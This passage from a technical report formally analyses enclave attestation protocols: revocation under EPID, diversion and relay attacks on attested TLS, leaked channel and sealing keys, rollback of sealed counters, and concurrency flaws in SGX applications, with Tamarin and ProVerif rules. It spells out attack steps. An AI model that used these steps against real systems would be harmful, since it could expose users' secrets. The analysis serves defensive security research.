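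In EPID's anonymous mode, the evidence contains no *p*, so the developer's rule cannot record one. The narrowest exception the developer can act on is "unless some member of this group has lost its key". The linkable mode is better in this respect because a party that once interacted with a machine under trustworthy conditions could recognise its signatures later, which comes close to a private named list.

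Revoking a machine is hard when its signatures are anonymous, so Brickell and Li designed EPID with two ways to do it. If the stolen key turns up, for example because the thief published it, Intel adds it to a list of known private keys, and verifiers reject any signature made with it. If the key hasn't turned up but someone has a suspicious signature, Intel can list the signature instead. Every machine must then include, with each new signature, a separate proof for each listed signature that it did not produce it. The machine that produced a listed signature cannot do this, so verifiers reject its new signatures without anyone learning which machine it is.

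As a last resort, Intel can revoke the whole group. Under Intel's manual, verifiers check for group revocation first, then private-key revocation, then signature revocation. Revoking the group immediately blocks attestations from the thief, but also from every honest machine that shares the public key.

Revocation is simpler with per-machine keys. Intel issues a certificate for each machine's Provisioning Certification Key, which signs a hash of the machine's attestation key. To revoke one machine without affecting others, Intel adds that machine's certificate to a public revocation list.

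In Tamarin, a rule can record Revoked(*p*), and a restriction can stop the developer from sending anything to a revoked machine:

```
restriction no_revoked_machine:
  "All p w #i #v. DevSent(p,w)@i & Revoked(p)@v ==> #i < #v"
```

This favors the defender, because it assumes that the developer learns of every revocation immediately. Even so, it gives no protection between the leak and the revocation, and the lemmas above still need their exception clauses.

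That period may be long, because the parties might only become suspicious when the weights appear somewhere else. The developer could then give Intel the evidence it had kept, and either scheme could shut out the signer, but the weights would already have been stolen. The parties also can't count on the host to report a break. Sardar, then a researcher at TU Dresden, pointed out in a February 2025 message to the engineers who maintain TLS that a hostile cloud provider has no incentive to announce that one of its own machines should be revoked.

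| Attestation scheme | A leak that endangers the session | How to shut out the stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| EPID, anonymous mode | Any member of the group | List the key, list one of its signatures, or revoke the whole group |
| Per-machine keys, any genuine machine accepted | Any certified machine | Chip maker revokes one certificate |
| Per-machine keys, named list | A machine on the list | Chip maker revokes the certificate, or the list's owner removes the machine |

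### Attested TLS and the missing server name

Connections to real enclaves often use TLS, the protocol behind secure web browsing. In ordinary TLS, a server proves its name with a certificate, in which a certification authority has signed the name together with the server's public key. Attested TLS adds evidence of what software the server runs. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) used ProVerif to analyse two attested TLS protocols and found that both had replaced the certificate with this evidence. The client could then check what software a server ran, but not whose server it was.

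One protocol was Intel's RA-TLS. Before any client connects, the server generates a key pair and obtains evidence over a hash of the public key. It puts the evidence into a self-signed certificate, sends the certificate during the TLS handshake, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. The other protocol, called the TLS draft in this report, was a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. It works much the same way, except that the client first sends a nonce and the server obtains new evidence containing it.

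#### Keys, leaks and goals

The model has three kinds of key. The attestation key is the same as in the worked protocol. The ephemeral key belongs to the software inside the protected virtual machine and corresponds to the channel key. The long-term key, which has no counterpart in the worked protocol, is stored in a separate security chip on the machine, and an ordinary certificate connects it to the server's name.

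In Sardar's *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (2025), any of the three keys may leak, and the attacker may also exploit weak hashing, key exchange or encryption. The model assumes that the machine measures its software correctly and that the client already knows the expected measurement and the genuine public keys. It leaves out attacks that change the software after the machine has measured it. It also treats the client and the party that checks the evidence as one participant, so, according to Sardar, it covers only some of the possible attacks.

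Each goal has an exception clause of the kind used for the worked protocol:

| Goal | May fail after | RA-TLS | TLS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Attestation key leak, weak hash | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Attestation key leak, weak hash | Fails | Holds |
| The client never connects using an attestation key the attacker knows | Attestation key leak | Holds | Holds |
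| The client never connects using an ephemeral key the attacker knows | Attestation or ephemeral key leak, weak hash or key exchange | Holds | Holds |
| The attacker does not know the key that encrypts the client's data | Attestation or ephemeral key leak, any weak cryptography | Holds | Holds |
| Server authentication (two properties) | Attestation or ephemeral key leak, any weak cryptography | Fails | Fails |
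| The evidence belongs to this connection (three properties) | Nothing | Fails | Fails |
| Client and server agree on all parameters | Attestation or ephemeral key leak, any weak cryptography | Fails | Fails |

RA-TLS fails on freshness because the server obtains its evidence in advance, without a nonce from the client. The goal about a known attestation key is nearly true by definition, since its clause makes an exception for the event that would give the attacker the key. Checking it is still useful for confirming that the protocol does not expose the key in some other way.

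The goals about the connection are what the study calls correlation properties. In ProVerif's notation, one of them looks roughly like this:

```
query ev: bitstring, x: bitstring, y: bitstring;
  event(clientState(ev, x)) && event(serverState(ev, y))
    ==> x = y.
```

If a client and a server both record the same evidence *ev*, they must also record the same connection secret. If the secrets can differ, an attacker may be able to relay evidence from a different machine.

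#### The diversion attacks

The central result is that server authentication fails even without a leaked key. The exception clause excludes any run in which an attestation key or an ephemeral key has leaked, so the attack ProVerif found involves neither leak. Sardar likewise reported to the TLS engineers that the TLS draft loses server authentication even if every part of the attestation mechanism is perfect.

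In that message's example, a client wants to reach its bank, but an attacker on the network diverts the connection to another machine that runs the same software in a genuine enclave. The evidence is valid and the measurement is as expected. The measurement doesn't include the machine's name, and the client has no ordinary certificate to check, so it accepts the connection knowing only that some genuine machine runs the right program.

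Leaking one attestation key makes the diversion far more dangerous. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack with two machines at one cloud provider. The client wants to connect to the first, and the attacker has the attestation key of the second. The attacker diverts the connection to the second machine, which runs different software, and signs evidence that combines the first machine's measurement with an ephemeral key of its own. The client trusts both attestation keys, so it accepts the evidence and sends its secrets. The second machine could be anywhere in the world, as long as nobody has revoked its certificate. This is the same attack as the one on the worked protocol, except for the TLS messages.

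The literature uses "diversion attack" for both cases. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) defines it by the attacker's access to an attestation key and counts TEE.fail and WireTap as practical examples. *TEE Anchor* uses the term for a diversion between two genuine machines with the same software, and argues that this is harmless unless the attacker can physically attack the second machine.

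For the worked protocol, that argument is mostly right. Its parties also accept any genuine machine, so an attacker can divert them without leaking anything. But the evaluation program contains both parties' public keys and accepts no commands from its host, so an uncompromised copy on another machine protects *w* and *t* just as well, and all five properties still hold. The bank's situation is different if other operators run the same server software with their own settings and administrators. The measurement would be identical, and a customer's password could reach the wrong operator through an enclave that worked correctly. A diversion can also move data out of the country where the law requires it to stay.

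#### Putting the certificate back

Sardar and colleagues recommend adding evidence to the ordinary certificate instead of replacing it, so that the client would check both a name and a measurement. This is difficult because the TLS message CertificateVerify, in which the server proves that it holds its private key, has room for only one such proof. The server would now need two, one for the long-term key and one for the ephemeral key.

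Sardar lists five ways around this within the handshake: change CertificateVerify, send it twice, define a new signature algorithm, add a separate attestation message, or change CertificateVerify and also put a value derived from the handshake's secret into the evidence. In ProVerif, all five restored server authentication and agreement on all parameters. Only the last tied the evidence to the connection's shared secret and to the keys that protect the handshake, and none tied it to the keys that protect the data sent afterwards.

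The exception clauses probably explain why client and server can agree on all parameters while the evidence is not tied to the connection. Agreement is allowed to fail if the ephemeral key leaks, but the connection goals have no exceptions, so they must hold despite that leak.

The same clauses limit what the restored server authentication proves about a leaked attestation key. Sardar argues that, with both checks in place, an attacker must compromise the specific machine the client wanted and can no longer use any other compromised machine. This is plausible because the attacker would also need the server's long-term key, but the proof doesn't establish it, because the clause as stated excuses every run in which an attestation key leaks. To test the claim, a modeller would narrow the exception to runs in which both keys leak.

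In the worked protocol, the equivalent repair is to add a second signature over pk(*ck*), *a* and *b*, made with a long-term key that both parties associate with the agreed host. An outsider with a stolen attestation key could not produce this signature. A dishonest host controls the machine's security chip and could sign with the long-term key, so it would again need only one leaked attestation key.

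The long-term key also has to reach the server. Sardar and colleagues give the example of a key broker, a service that releases secrets to any virtual machine whose evidence contains the right measurement. If the broker releases the long-term key this way, an attacker with a leaked attestation key can forge evidence, obtain the long-term key, and then pass both of the client's checks. The long-term key adds protection only if whoever issues it identifies the machine by something other than this evidence.

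They doubt that the identifiers in today's evidence can do this job. The fields for a platform's identity and owner are usually empty, they write, and an operator can always supply the identifier of a machine it has compromised. The objection is fair if the client relies on the operator to say which machine is the right one. It is weaker if the client got a list of machines in advance from somebody it trusts, since a key stolen from an unlisted machine would fail the comparison.

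Sardar now favours leaving the TLS handshake unchanged and attesting afterwards, and is a co-author of the proposal to do this. The server first completes an ordinary handshake with its long-term key. The client then sends a nonce and receives evidence tied to that connection. In the February 2025 message, Sardar expected an early draft of this design to be vulnerable to both diversion attacks. By July 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on attestation after the handshake, but a formal proof was still in progress.

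Industry has largely moved in the same direction. According to Sardar, the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group and the IETF have acknowledged the diversion attacks. The TLS draft was withdrawn in July 2026, after further attacks on attestation during the handshake. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that developers had archived or replaced every implementation it identified except Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing.

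## A leaked channel key and evidence relayed from another machine

An attacker can also misuse evidence without forging it or compromising the attestation key. In a relay attack, the attacker forwards a party's challenge to a genuine enclave, usually on another machine, and presents that enclave's authentic evidence as its own. The attack works if nothing in the evidence ties it to the connection that will carry the party's secrets. It can also work if the evidence names a channel key that has leaked.

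*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), the paper behind RA-TLS, warned of a compromised endpoint that claims a third system's properties. It proposed linking the evidence to the channel in the server's certificate, partly because this required few changes to the TLS library. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) calls such a link channel binding, which assures a party that it is talking to the same environment that produced the evidence.

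### A relay that needs no leaked key

Suppose a programmer simplified step 2 of the worked protocol so that the evidence gave *m* and the hash of the two nonces, but left out pk(*ck*). The evidence would still be fresh and would still name the right program. An attacker on the network could then do this:

1. The developer sends *a* and the evaluator sends *b*. The attacker forwards both to a genuine evaluation enclave on any machine.
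2. The enclave returns pk(*ck*), the machine's certificate, and evidence giving *m* and the hash of *a* and *b*.
3. The attacker generates its own key pair, *z* and pk(*z*), puts pk(*z*) in place of pk(*ck*), and passes everything on.
4. The certificate, signature, measurement and nonces are all correct, so each party encrypts its input to pk(*z*). The attacker decrypts both.
5. The attacker signs a score with *z*, and both parties accept it.

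Tamarin should find this attack even with every leak rule switched off. An exception clause for compromises cannot exclude the attack, because the trace contains no compromise.

The real worked protocol stops the attack at step 3, because the hash in the evidence covers pk(*ck*). The attacker can still connect the parties to an enclave on a machine they did not expect, but this diversion is the harmless kind, and all five properties hold.

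*TEE Anchor* makes a similar distinction for TLS. It calls a construction robust if the evidence covers session data such as the server's certificate, and weak if the evidence covers only a nonce. It also suggests that proof of the machine's owner helps against relays, but this only works with a robust construction. In the attack above, the evidence could come from a machine that a trusted organisation owns, so the ownership check would pass.

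### A relay with a leaked channel key

Attested TLS usually puts the server's public key in the evidence, but this key authenticates the connection and, unlike the key in the worked protocol, doesn't encrypt anything. A TLS 1.3 connection starts with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which the client and server pick secret numbers *x* and *y* and send each other g^x and g^y. Both can then compute g^xy, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they derive the connection's encryption keys from it. The server then signs the handshake in the CertificateVerify message. In RA-TLS and the TLS draft, the evidence covers the public key that verifies this signature.

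An attacker with a copy of that signing key can therefore run a handshake of its own:

1. The client sends g^x and an attestation nonce, and the attacker intercepts them.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine server, sends it the same nonce, and receives fresh evidence that covers the nonce and the server's public key.
3. The attacker picks its own *z*, answers the client with g^z and the borrowed evidence, and signs this handshake with the stolen key.
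4. The client finds that the evidence is genuine and fresh and that the signature matches the key in it. It sends its data under keys derived from g^xz, which the attacker can compute.
5. The attacker reads the data and can pass it on to the genuine server to avoid suspicion.

CVE-2026-33697, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, describes this flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in enclaves. It covers both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

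Ordinary software inside the virtual machine usually generates and stores the channel key, so this key can leak while the attestation key stays safe. An operator may also load the channel key from outside and keep a copy. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, add that the key may be predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, and software may use such values to generate keys. Evidence does not reveal the problem, because AMD's firmware signs the data field without interpreting it. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, propose protecting the key with SVSM, a small trusted module that runs inside the virtual machine but beneath its operating system.

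The leak rule for the worked protocol is short. It assumes that step 2 also stores the persistent fact !ChanKey(*p*, *ck*):

```
rule Leak_channel_key:
  [ !ChanKey(p, ck) ]
  --[ LeakChan(p, ck) ]->
  [ Out(ck) ]
```

The same rule covers a predictable key, since the attacker learns *ck* in either case. It does not cover two enclaves that produce the same key because they start from copies of the same random number generator state. Tamarin's Fr fact never supplies a value twice, so the modeller would need another rule to give two enclaves the same key.

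### Seven ways to tie evidence to a TLS connection

If a leaked signing key defeats evidence that covers the public key, perhaps the evidence should cover something else. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, accepted at ESORICS in 2026) used ProVerif to compare seven candidates for the data field when the server attests during the handshake. The model already included a fix for the diversion attacks, so any relay ProVerif found would be a separate problem.

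They defined three levels of binding, according to which secret the evidence fixes:

| Level | Secret | What the secret depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy | The two key shares, g^x and g^y |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | g^xy and the complete opening messages of both sides |
| 3 | The client's application key, which encrypts its actual data | g^xy and every message up to the server's last handshake message, Finished |

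The three levels have correlation properties G1, G2 and G3, respectively, of the kind introduced for the TLS draft. G3 implies G2 and G2 implies G1, because each later secret depends on all the inputs to the earlier one.

One candidate, the early exporter, needs explaining. An exporter is a value that TLS derives from the handshake for use elsewhere. The early one is available as soon as the client has sent its opening message, and in this model it depends only on that message. Sardar and colleagues list these results:

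| Value in the data field | Highest level reached | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None | Meta's Private Processing, earlier design |
| Client's attestation nonce | None | |
| Early exporter | 1 | |
| Server's public key | None | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | 1 | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | None | Cocos AI up to 0.8.2, Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's reference code, Meta's updated design |
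| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | 1 | Version 06 of the TLS draft |
| Proposed repair | 2 | |

Failures at level 1 have two causes. With a nonce alone, the attacker only has to forward the nonce to a genuine machine, and doesn't need a copy of the key named in any evidence. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes an attack that works when the data field contains a public key, but the attacker needs the matching private key, which must have leaked or been accessible to someone outside the enclave. In both cases, if the client also checks an ordinary certificate, the attacker needs that certificate's key too. In an evaluation between rivals, a dishonest host may already have it.

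The early exporter probably reaches level 1 because the client's opening message contains g^x. The attacker must forward that message unchanged to get matching evidence, but then it knows neither *x* nor *y*, so it cannot decrypt the part of the server's reply that carries the evidence.

Sardar and colleagues still class all seven candidates as vulnerable to relays, since none reaches level 3. This standard is strict, because a failed correlation property does not by itself mean the attacker can read the client's data. A modeller should check both the correlation property and, in a separate query, whether the attacker knows the client's key.

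Like the last of the five fixes for the diversion attacks, the proposed repair changes CertificateVerify and adds a value derived from the shared secret to the evidence. It reaches only level 2 because the server has to send its evidence before its Finished message. The application key depends on Finished, so the evidence cannot cover that key. The IETF group working on attested connections cannot add a later handshake message because its charter rules out changes to TLS.

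A modeller can switch between candidates by changing a single value in the published ProVerif files. Some IETF participants reproduced the flaw this way, and others built their own models. The security firm Trail of Bits had missed the flaw when it reviewed Meta's system without formal methods.

Since version 0.9.0, Cocos AI has attested after the handshake. Edgeless Systems added an optional workaround to Contrast in version 1.16.0 that checks hardware identifiers, but users who enable it have to trust Edgeless Systems to supply the right ones.

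### Attesting during or after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues conclude that developers should abandon attestation during the handshake, mainly because the server produces the evidence before authenticating itself, so the client ties the evidence to an unknown party. After the handshake, both sides share the application key, and the evidence can cover a value derived from it. Attesting at this point adds one round trip.

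They also give practical reasons. During the handshake, any client can obtain details of the server's hardware and firmware before the server knows who the client is. The evidence mostly describes how the machine started, since information about the running system may not exist yet. Attestation can also delay the handshake until it times out. If a client wants to check the server again later, it needs attestation after the handshake anyway, and they see no security property that the earlier check adds in that case.

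That is a good argument for the simpler design, but not a proof that it is secure. In November 2026, Sardar and colleagues still wrote that they "believe" attestation after the handshake can reach level 3.

The engineers who favour attestation during the handshake have answered with *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), a revised design that continues the withdrawn TLS draft. Its motivation is that TLS authenticates endpoints with long-term credentials, which are not evidence of the state of the software behind them. The revision changes the value in the data field and adds optional attestation after the handshake for repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still contains no shared secret. Fossati, who co-wrote the revised design, has also written drafts with Sardar.

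The result about public keys matters because a copied signing key can stay useful for longer than a connection's encryption keys. Encryption keys expose one connection, whereas a signing key that the server keeps for a month lets the attacker impersonate the server to every client for that month, from anywhere. Still, an attacker that can copy a key from inside an enclave may also be able to copy the connection's encryption keys, and then no choice of data field protects the client.

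Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the research but rejects headlines that declared confidential computing broken. It argues that one way of attaching attestation to a connection needs replacing. Anjuna sells software for enclaves, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is correct. The nonce-only attack works even on perfect hardware, so the fix has to be in the protocol, though a better protocol would not stop TEE.fail from extracting keys.

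Severity scores have confused this comparison. CVE-2026-33697 scores 7.5 out of 10 and Fabricked scores 5.9, while TEE.fail has no entry because Intel and AMD declared physical attacks out of scope. That exclusion has no bearing on how much an attacker gains, yet Sardar and colleagues take the scores as a sign that attested TLS is among the weakest links in the field. By late November, they had counted 39 published advisories related to attestation during the handshake, but these also cover faults in parsing, key storage and authorisation.

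### TLSLatch: no data before the evidence

Gu and colleagues propose a third arrangement, TLSLatch, which runs attestation alongside an ordinary TLS handshake. The client sends no data until attestation succeeds. TLSLatch requires no changes to the application, the TLS library or the certificates.

On the server, a small program inside the protected virtual machine monitors outgoing traffic and records each g^y and the local connection that sent it. It produces evidence over a hash of g^y, the type of Diffie-Hellman group and a label for the server's role. It never accepts a g^y from whoever requests the evidence, because an attacker could then have its own value attested. On the client, a gate lets the opening message out and holds back everything after it. The client computes the same hash from the g^y it received and compares it with the evidence. If they match, the gate releases the data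 and stops intervening; otherwise it drops the data.

A stolen certificate key does not defeat this. If the attacker answers with its own g^z, it has no evidence for that value. If it passes on the server's g^y, the client accepts, but the attacker knows neither *x* nor *y* and cannot compute the encryption keys. Gu and colleagues prove by hand that an attacker with only the certificate key can do no better than guess the client's request, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography.

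Their proof rests on four assumptions:

- Nobody can forge evidence or find two inputs with the same hash.
- The software in the virtual machine keeps *y* secret, and the observer endorses only values that this software generated.
- The gate releases nothing early.
- TLS itself is secure.

The proof does not cover resumed connections, data sent with the opening message, or TLSLatch's faster batch mode. In that mode, the client sends its data first and confirms many connections later, too late to prevent data theft.

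In the dispute about shared secrets, Sardar and colleagues state as a rule that the evidence must contain one, but the evidence in TLSLatch contains g^y, which is public. The security argument still works because g^y is the half of the exchange that produces the encryption keys, and only the holder of *y* can use it. If the argument is right, the evidence can prevent relays by containing either a shared secret or a fresh public value whose private half is needed for decryption. The worked protocol uses the second method, with pk(*ck*) in the role of g^y.

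Gu and colleagues compare existing designs by the key an attacker would have to copy and by how long the copy stays useful. Their comparison includes the services that Alibaba and Apple run to process private AI requests, and TLS+RA, an earlier design that ties evidence to the shared secret. The last row of this selection is added by hand:

| Design | Key to copy | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with an ordinary certificate | The certificate's own key | As long as the server keeps the key |
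| RA-TLS with a self-signed certificate | The signing key in the evidence | Until the operator renews it |
| Alibaba's confidential AI service | The node's key for agreeing on session keys | Until the operator renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The node's decryption key | Until the operator renews it |
| TLS+RA and TLSLatch | The server's *y* | One connection |
| Worked protocol | *ck* | One run |

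In the first row, an attacker who steals one key can pass both the identity check and the attestation check. Gu and colleagues advise keeping the two keys separate so that an attacker has to steal both.

TLSLatch also has fairly low overhead. In tests on a protected virtual machine from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, one-kilobyte requests took 57% to 66% less time with TLSLatch than with TNG, an open-source gateway, in its mode that wraps the whole TLS connection in a second encrypted tunnel.

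### Borrowed GPU evidence

A large model needs a GPU, and a protected GPU issues its own evidence. The parties must then check the evidence for both the virtual machine and the GPU, and verify that the two belong together.

TEE.fail exploited the absence of such a link in an attack on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX. Chuang and colleagues forged the virtual machine's evidence with their extracted key. They needed no stolen key for the GPU, because they could present genuine NVIDIA evidence from a different computer. A tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model both passed attestation this way while running without any protection.

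In a model, the missing link is easy to overlook. A modeller might write this rule for the GPU, where *g* identifies the GPU and *n* is the challenge:

```
rule GPU_evidence:
  [ !GpuKey(g, gk), In(n) ]
  -->
  [ Out(sign(<'gpu', g, n>, gk)) ]

lemma gpu_is_in_this_machine:
  "All p g n #i. AcceptBoth(p,g,n)@i ==>
     (Ex #j. Installed(g,p)@j & #j < #i)"
```

AcceptBoth marks a party accepting both pieces of evidence for one session, and Installed records which GPU sits in which machine. The lemma fails if the party checks only that both pieces are genuine and carry its nonce *n*, because the attacker can forward *n* to a GPU in any machine.

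How much this matters depends on who checks the GPU. If the evaluation program checks it from inside a sound enclave and sends the weights only over an encrypted link to that same GPU, relayed evidence doesn't help the attacker, who cannot complete the link. The parties can tell from the program's measurement that this check took place. If the attacker has forged the enclave's evidence, no honest program is checking the GPU, so GPU evidence that covers only a nonce gives the parties no additional protection against a leaked attestation key.

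*PRA-TLS* (2026) links two components on the same machine with a key that both can derive from the processor. One enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce with that key, and the other decrypts it and compares the result with the nonce it sent for the evidence. If an attacker relays the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. A GPU cannot derive the processor's key, so it would need a different link, such as evidence that covers the virtual machine's channel key.

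### Verdict for the worked protocol

A leaked channel key does the same damage to secrecy and integrity as a read breach, but it leaves the run limit intact because the attacker does not get the sealing key. The columns below assume that no other key leaks:

| Property | Relay, protocol as written | Relay, evidence without pk(*ck*) | Channel key leaks, protocol as written | Channel key leaks, score in labelled evidence |
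|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight secrecy | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Test secrecy | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Result integrity | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Agreement | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Run limit | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

In the third column, the run limit again counts only runs of the genuine program. The attacker can sign an extra score that no run produced, and both parties will accept it. This works only in the session whose key leaked, because the evidence ties *ck* to that session's nonces and the next enclave generates a new key.

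A precise exception clause can reflect this limit. If DevSent also records the public key to which the developer encrypted, weight secrecy becomes:

```
lemma weights_unless_their_channel_key:
  "All p k w #i #j. DevSent(p,k,w)@i & K(w)@j ==>
     (Ex q ck #l #r. DevSent(q,pk(ck),w)@l
        & LeakChan(q,ck)@r)"
```

We can show by hand that this holds when channel keys are the only secrets that leak. The attacker can learn the weights only if the developer encrypted them to a key that leaked. The clause allows the leak to come before or after the encryption, because an attacker who recorded the ciphertext can decrypt it whenever *ck* becomes available.

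## A leaked sealing key and rolled-back state

A stolen sealing key stays useful for as long as the machine runs the same program, because the processor derives the same key every time, whereas a stolen channel key is useful for only one run of the worked protocol. The sealing key in that protocol protects only the run counter, so if nothing else leaks, only the run limit fails, and weight secrecy, test secrecy, result integrity and agreement still hold. An attacker can also break the run limit without any key, by rolling back the stored state.

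### Replaying a file and forging one

The host can copy the sealed counter while one run is left, let the enclave use up that run, and then restore the copy. The old file is authentic, so the enclave runs again. With the sealing key, an attacker can also write a file that no enclave produced, such as one that grants a thousand runs.

The baseline model rules out both attacks because it keeps the counter in a linear fact, which the host cannot touch. To grant rollback in Tamarin, the modeller doesn't need a leak rule. It is enough to send the sealed file out over the attacker's network and read it back from there, because the attacker keeps a copy of everything it sees:

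```
rule Set_up_counter:
  [ !Chip(p, chip), Fr(~v) ]
  --[ SetUp(p) ]->
  [ Out(senc(<'1', ~v>, kdf(chip, 'eval'))) ]

rule Score_once:
  [ Inputs(p, ck, a, b, w, t), !Chip(p, chip), Fr(~u),
    In(senc(<'1', v>, kdf(chip, 'eval'))) ]
  --[ Load(p, v), Run(p),
      Scored(p, a, b, w, t, score(w, t)) ]->
  [ Out(senc(<'0', ~u>, kdf(chip, 'eval'))),
    Out(<score(w, t), sign(<a, b, score(w, t)>, ck)>) ]

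restriction set_up_once:
  "All p #i #j. SetUp(p)@i & SetUp(p)@j ==> #i = #j"
```

`Inputs` represents an enclave that has checked and decrypted both parties' inputs. The allowance is one run, so the file contains either '1' or '0', plus a fresh label unique to that file. Without the key, the attacker cannot build a term that `Score_once` accepts, but it can deliver the same genuine file twice.

A replay is just a message delivery, so the trace contains no leak event for an exception clause to name. The clause can refer to the repeated label instead:

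```
lemma run_limit_unless_replayed:
  "All p #i #j. Run(p)@i & Run(p)@j ==>
     #i = #j
     | (Ex v #k #l. Load(p,v)@k & Load(p,v)@l & #k < #l)"
```

A short proof by hand shows this. Only the set-up step creates a file containing '1', and it happens once per machine, so two runs must have loaded the same file. To restore the baseline, a modeller can add a restriction that no label loads twice.

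These rules also cover the case where the host starts two enclaves and gives both the current file at the same moment. Both enclaves run, even though neither file is old. The linear fact in the baseline model hid this case because the first enclave to open the counter removes it, so the second cannot open it.

The leak rule for the sealing key is:

```
rule Leak_eval_sealing_key:
  [ !Chip(p, chip) ]
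  --[ LeakEvalSeal(p) ]->
  [ Out(kdf(chip, 'eval')) ]
```

This rule reveals the evaluation program's sealing key, whereas the earlier Leak_sealing_key rule revealed the key that Intel's own enclaves use, which SGAxe used to decrypt the stored attestation key. The attacker can now seal '1' with a label it makes up, so two runs can load two different files and run_limit_unless_replayed fails. The lemma needs LeakEvalSeal(*p*) as a further exception to hold again.

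The difference between rollback and a leaked sealing key matters more if a program stores secrets. Suppose the enclave sealed the weights so that the developer wouldn't have to send them again. Rollback alone would not reveal them, but a leaked sealing key would, even from copies that the host made years earlier.

A program that ties its sealing key to the signer is more exposed, because one leaked key can decrypt the sealed files of every program from that signer on the machine. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) also describes software rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an outdated enclave program with known flaws to access the data sealed under that version.

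### What extra runs reveal

Suppose the developer suspects that a particular question is in the evaluator's tests. It submits weights that answer the question correctly, then almost identical weights that answer it wrongly. If the score drops, the question is in the tests. The developer can compare every later run with the first, so *k* + 1 runs are enough to check *k* guesses one at a time.

A dishonest evaluator can do something similar by submitting a single question as the whole test. The score then reveals whether the model answers that question correctly. With enough runs, the evaluator could collect the data to train an imitation of the model. Both attacks require the other party's software to answer every request automatically.

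Tamarin would still report that test secrecy and weight secrecy hold, because the symbolic model does not represent what scores reveal. A modeller who checked only secrecy would conclude that rollback does no harm, so the run limit has to be a separate property.

### Modeling enclave state in Tamarin

Jangid and colleagues built Tamarin models for this kind of problem and used them to find flaws in three open-source SGX applications. They studied state continuity, which in its older form requires a protected program to resume from its previous state after a crash or restart. They broadened it to require that the program always works on the expected state, even if the host restarts it, pauses it or runs several threads at once.

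Their attacker controls the operating system. It can start any number of enclaves and threads, call an enclave's functions in any order with any arguments, pause an enclave at a chosen instruction, and invent the answer whenever the enclave asks for something from outside. To represent this, they model each part of an SGX program as follows:

- **Threads.** A thread is a sequence of rules, each of which passes a linear fact to the next, so the steps run in order and only once. The fact that starts a thread is persistent if the enclave allows several threads and linear if it allows only one. Tamarin executes each rule as a single unit, so the modeller must split the program into separate rules wherever a pause could matter.
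- **Derived keys.** A sealing key is a hash of the platform's secret identity, the identity of the program or its signer, and the word "seal". Two enclaves get the same key only if they share those identities.
- **Sealed storage.** The enclave sends encrypted data out on the public network and receives it back from there, which permits rollback.
- **Monotonic counters.** A monotonic counter is a number in hardware that can only go up. SGX programs reach theirs through a privileged Intel enclave that talks to a separate security processor. The model has one rule each to create, read and increment a counter. Requests and answers travel over a private channel, and each pair carries a fresh value so that the attacker cannot match an answer to the wrong request.

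The counters and the variables in enclave memory need values that change. A linear fact could hold such a value, but every read would have to consume the fact and produce it again, and the resulting loops slow Tamarin's search. Jangid and colleagues use persistent facts instead. Each new value gets a fresh pointer, and the old values remain in the model. Two restrictions, with variable names changed here, stop the program from using old ones:

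```
restriction no_read_after_update:
  "All o x #i #j. Read(o,x)@i & Free(o,x)@j ==> #i < #j"

restriction one_update_per_value:
  "All o x #i #j. Free(o,x)@i & Free(o,x)@j ==> #i = #j"
```

Here *o* identifies who may use the variable and *x* is the pointer. A rule records Read when it reads a value and Free when it replaces one. The first restriction prevents rules from reading a value after it has been replaced, and the second allows each value only one successor. These restrictions suit enclave memory and hardware counters because the host cannot restore their old contents in this attacker model. Applying them to a sealed file would remove the rollback attack from the model.

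### Three flaws and their repairs

Hyperledger Sawtooth, a framework for building blockchains, uses a lottery of waiting times to choose which node writes the next block. Each node's enclave draws a random wait, and the node with the shortest wait wins after showing a certificate that it waited. The enclave increments a hardware counter when the wait begins and records the value. When the wait ends, it reads the counter, checks that the value has not changed, issues the certificate, and increments the counter to prevent a second certificate.

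Tamarin found an attack in which a host runs two copies of the enclave that share the counter. Both copies read the counter before either increments it, so both issue a certificate for the same wait. The fix is to increment the counter, rather than read it, at the start of the final step.

SGXEnabledAccess lets patients share medical readings with a health service. A gateway in the patient's home sends regular signals, each with a higher number than the last, to confirm that the service may still use the data. The service's enclave keeps the latest number in memory and rejects any signal whose number is not higher. But the host can deliver one signal to two threads and pause each between the check and the update, so that both accept it. An attacker could use stale signals this way to keep access longer than the patient intended. Jangid and colleagues added a lock so that only one thread at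 a time can check and update the number.

BI-SGX stores sealed records for researchers, who request them by index. The untrusted database maps each index to a record, so the host can answer a request for one record with another. The fix puts the index inside the sealed record, and the enclave checks it against the request.

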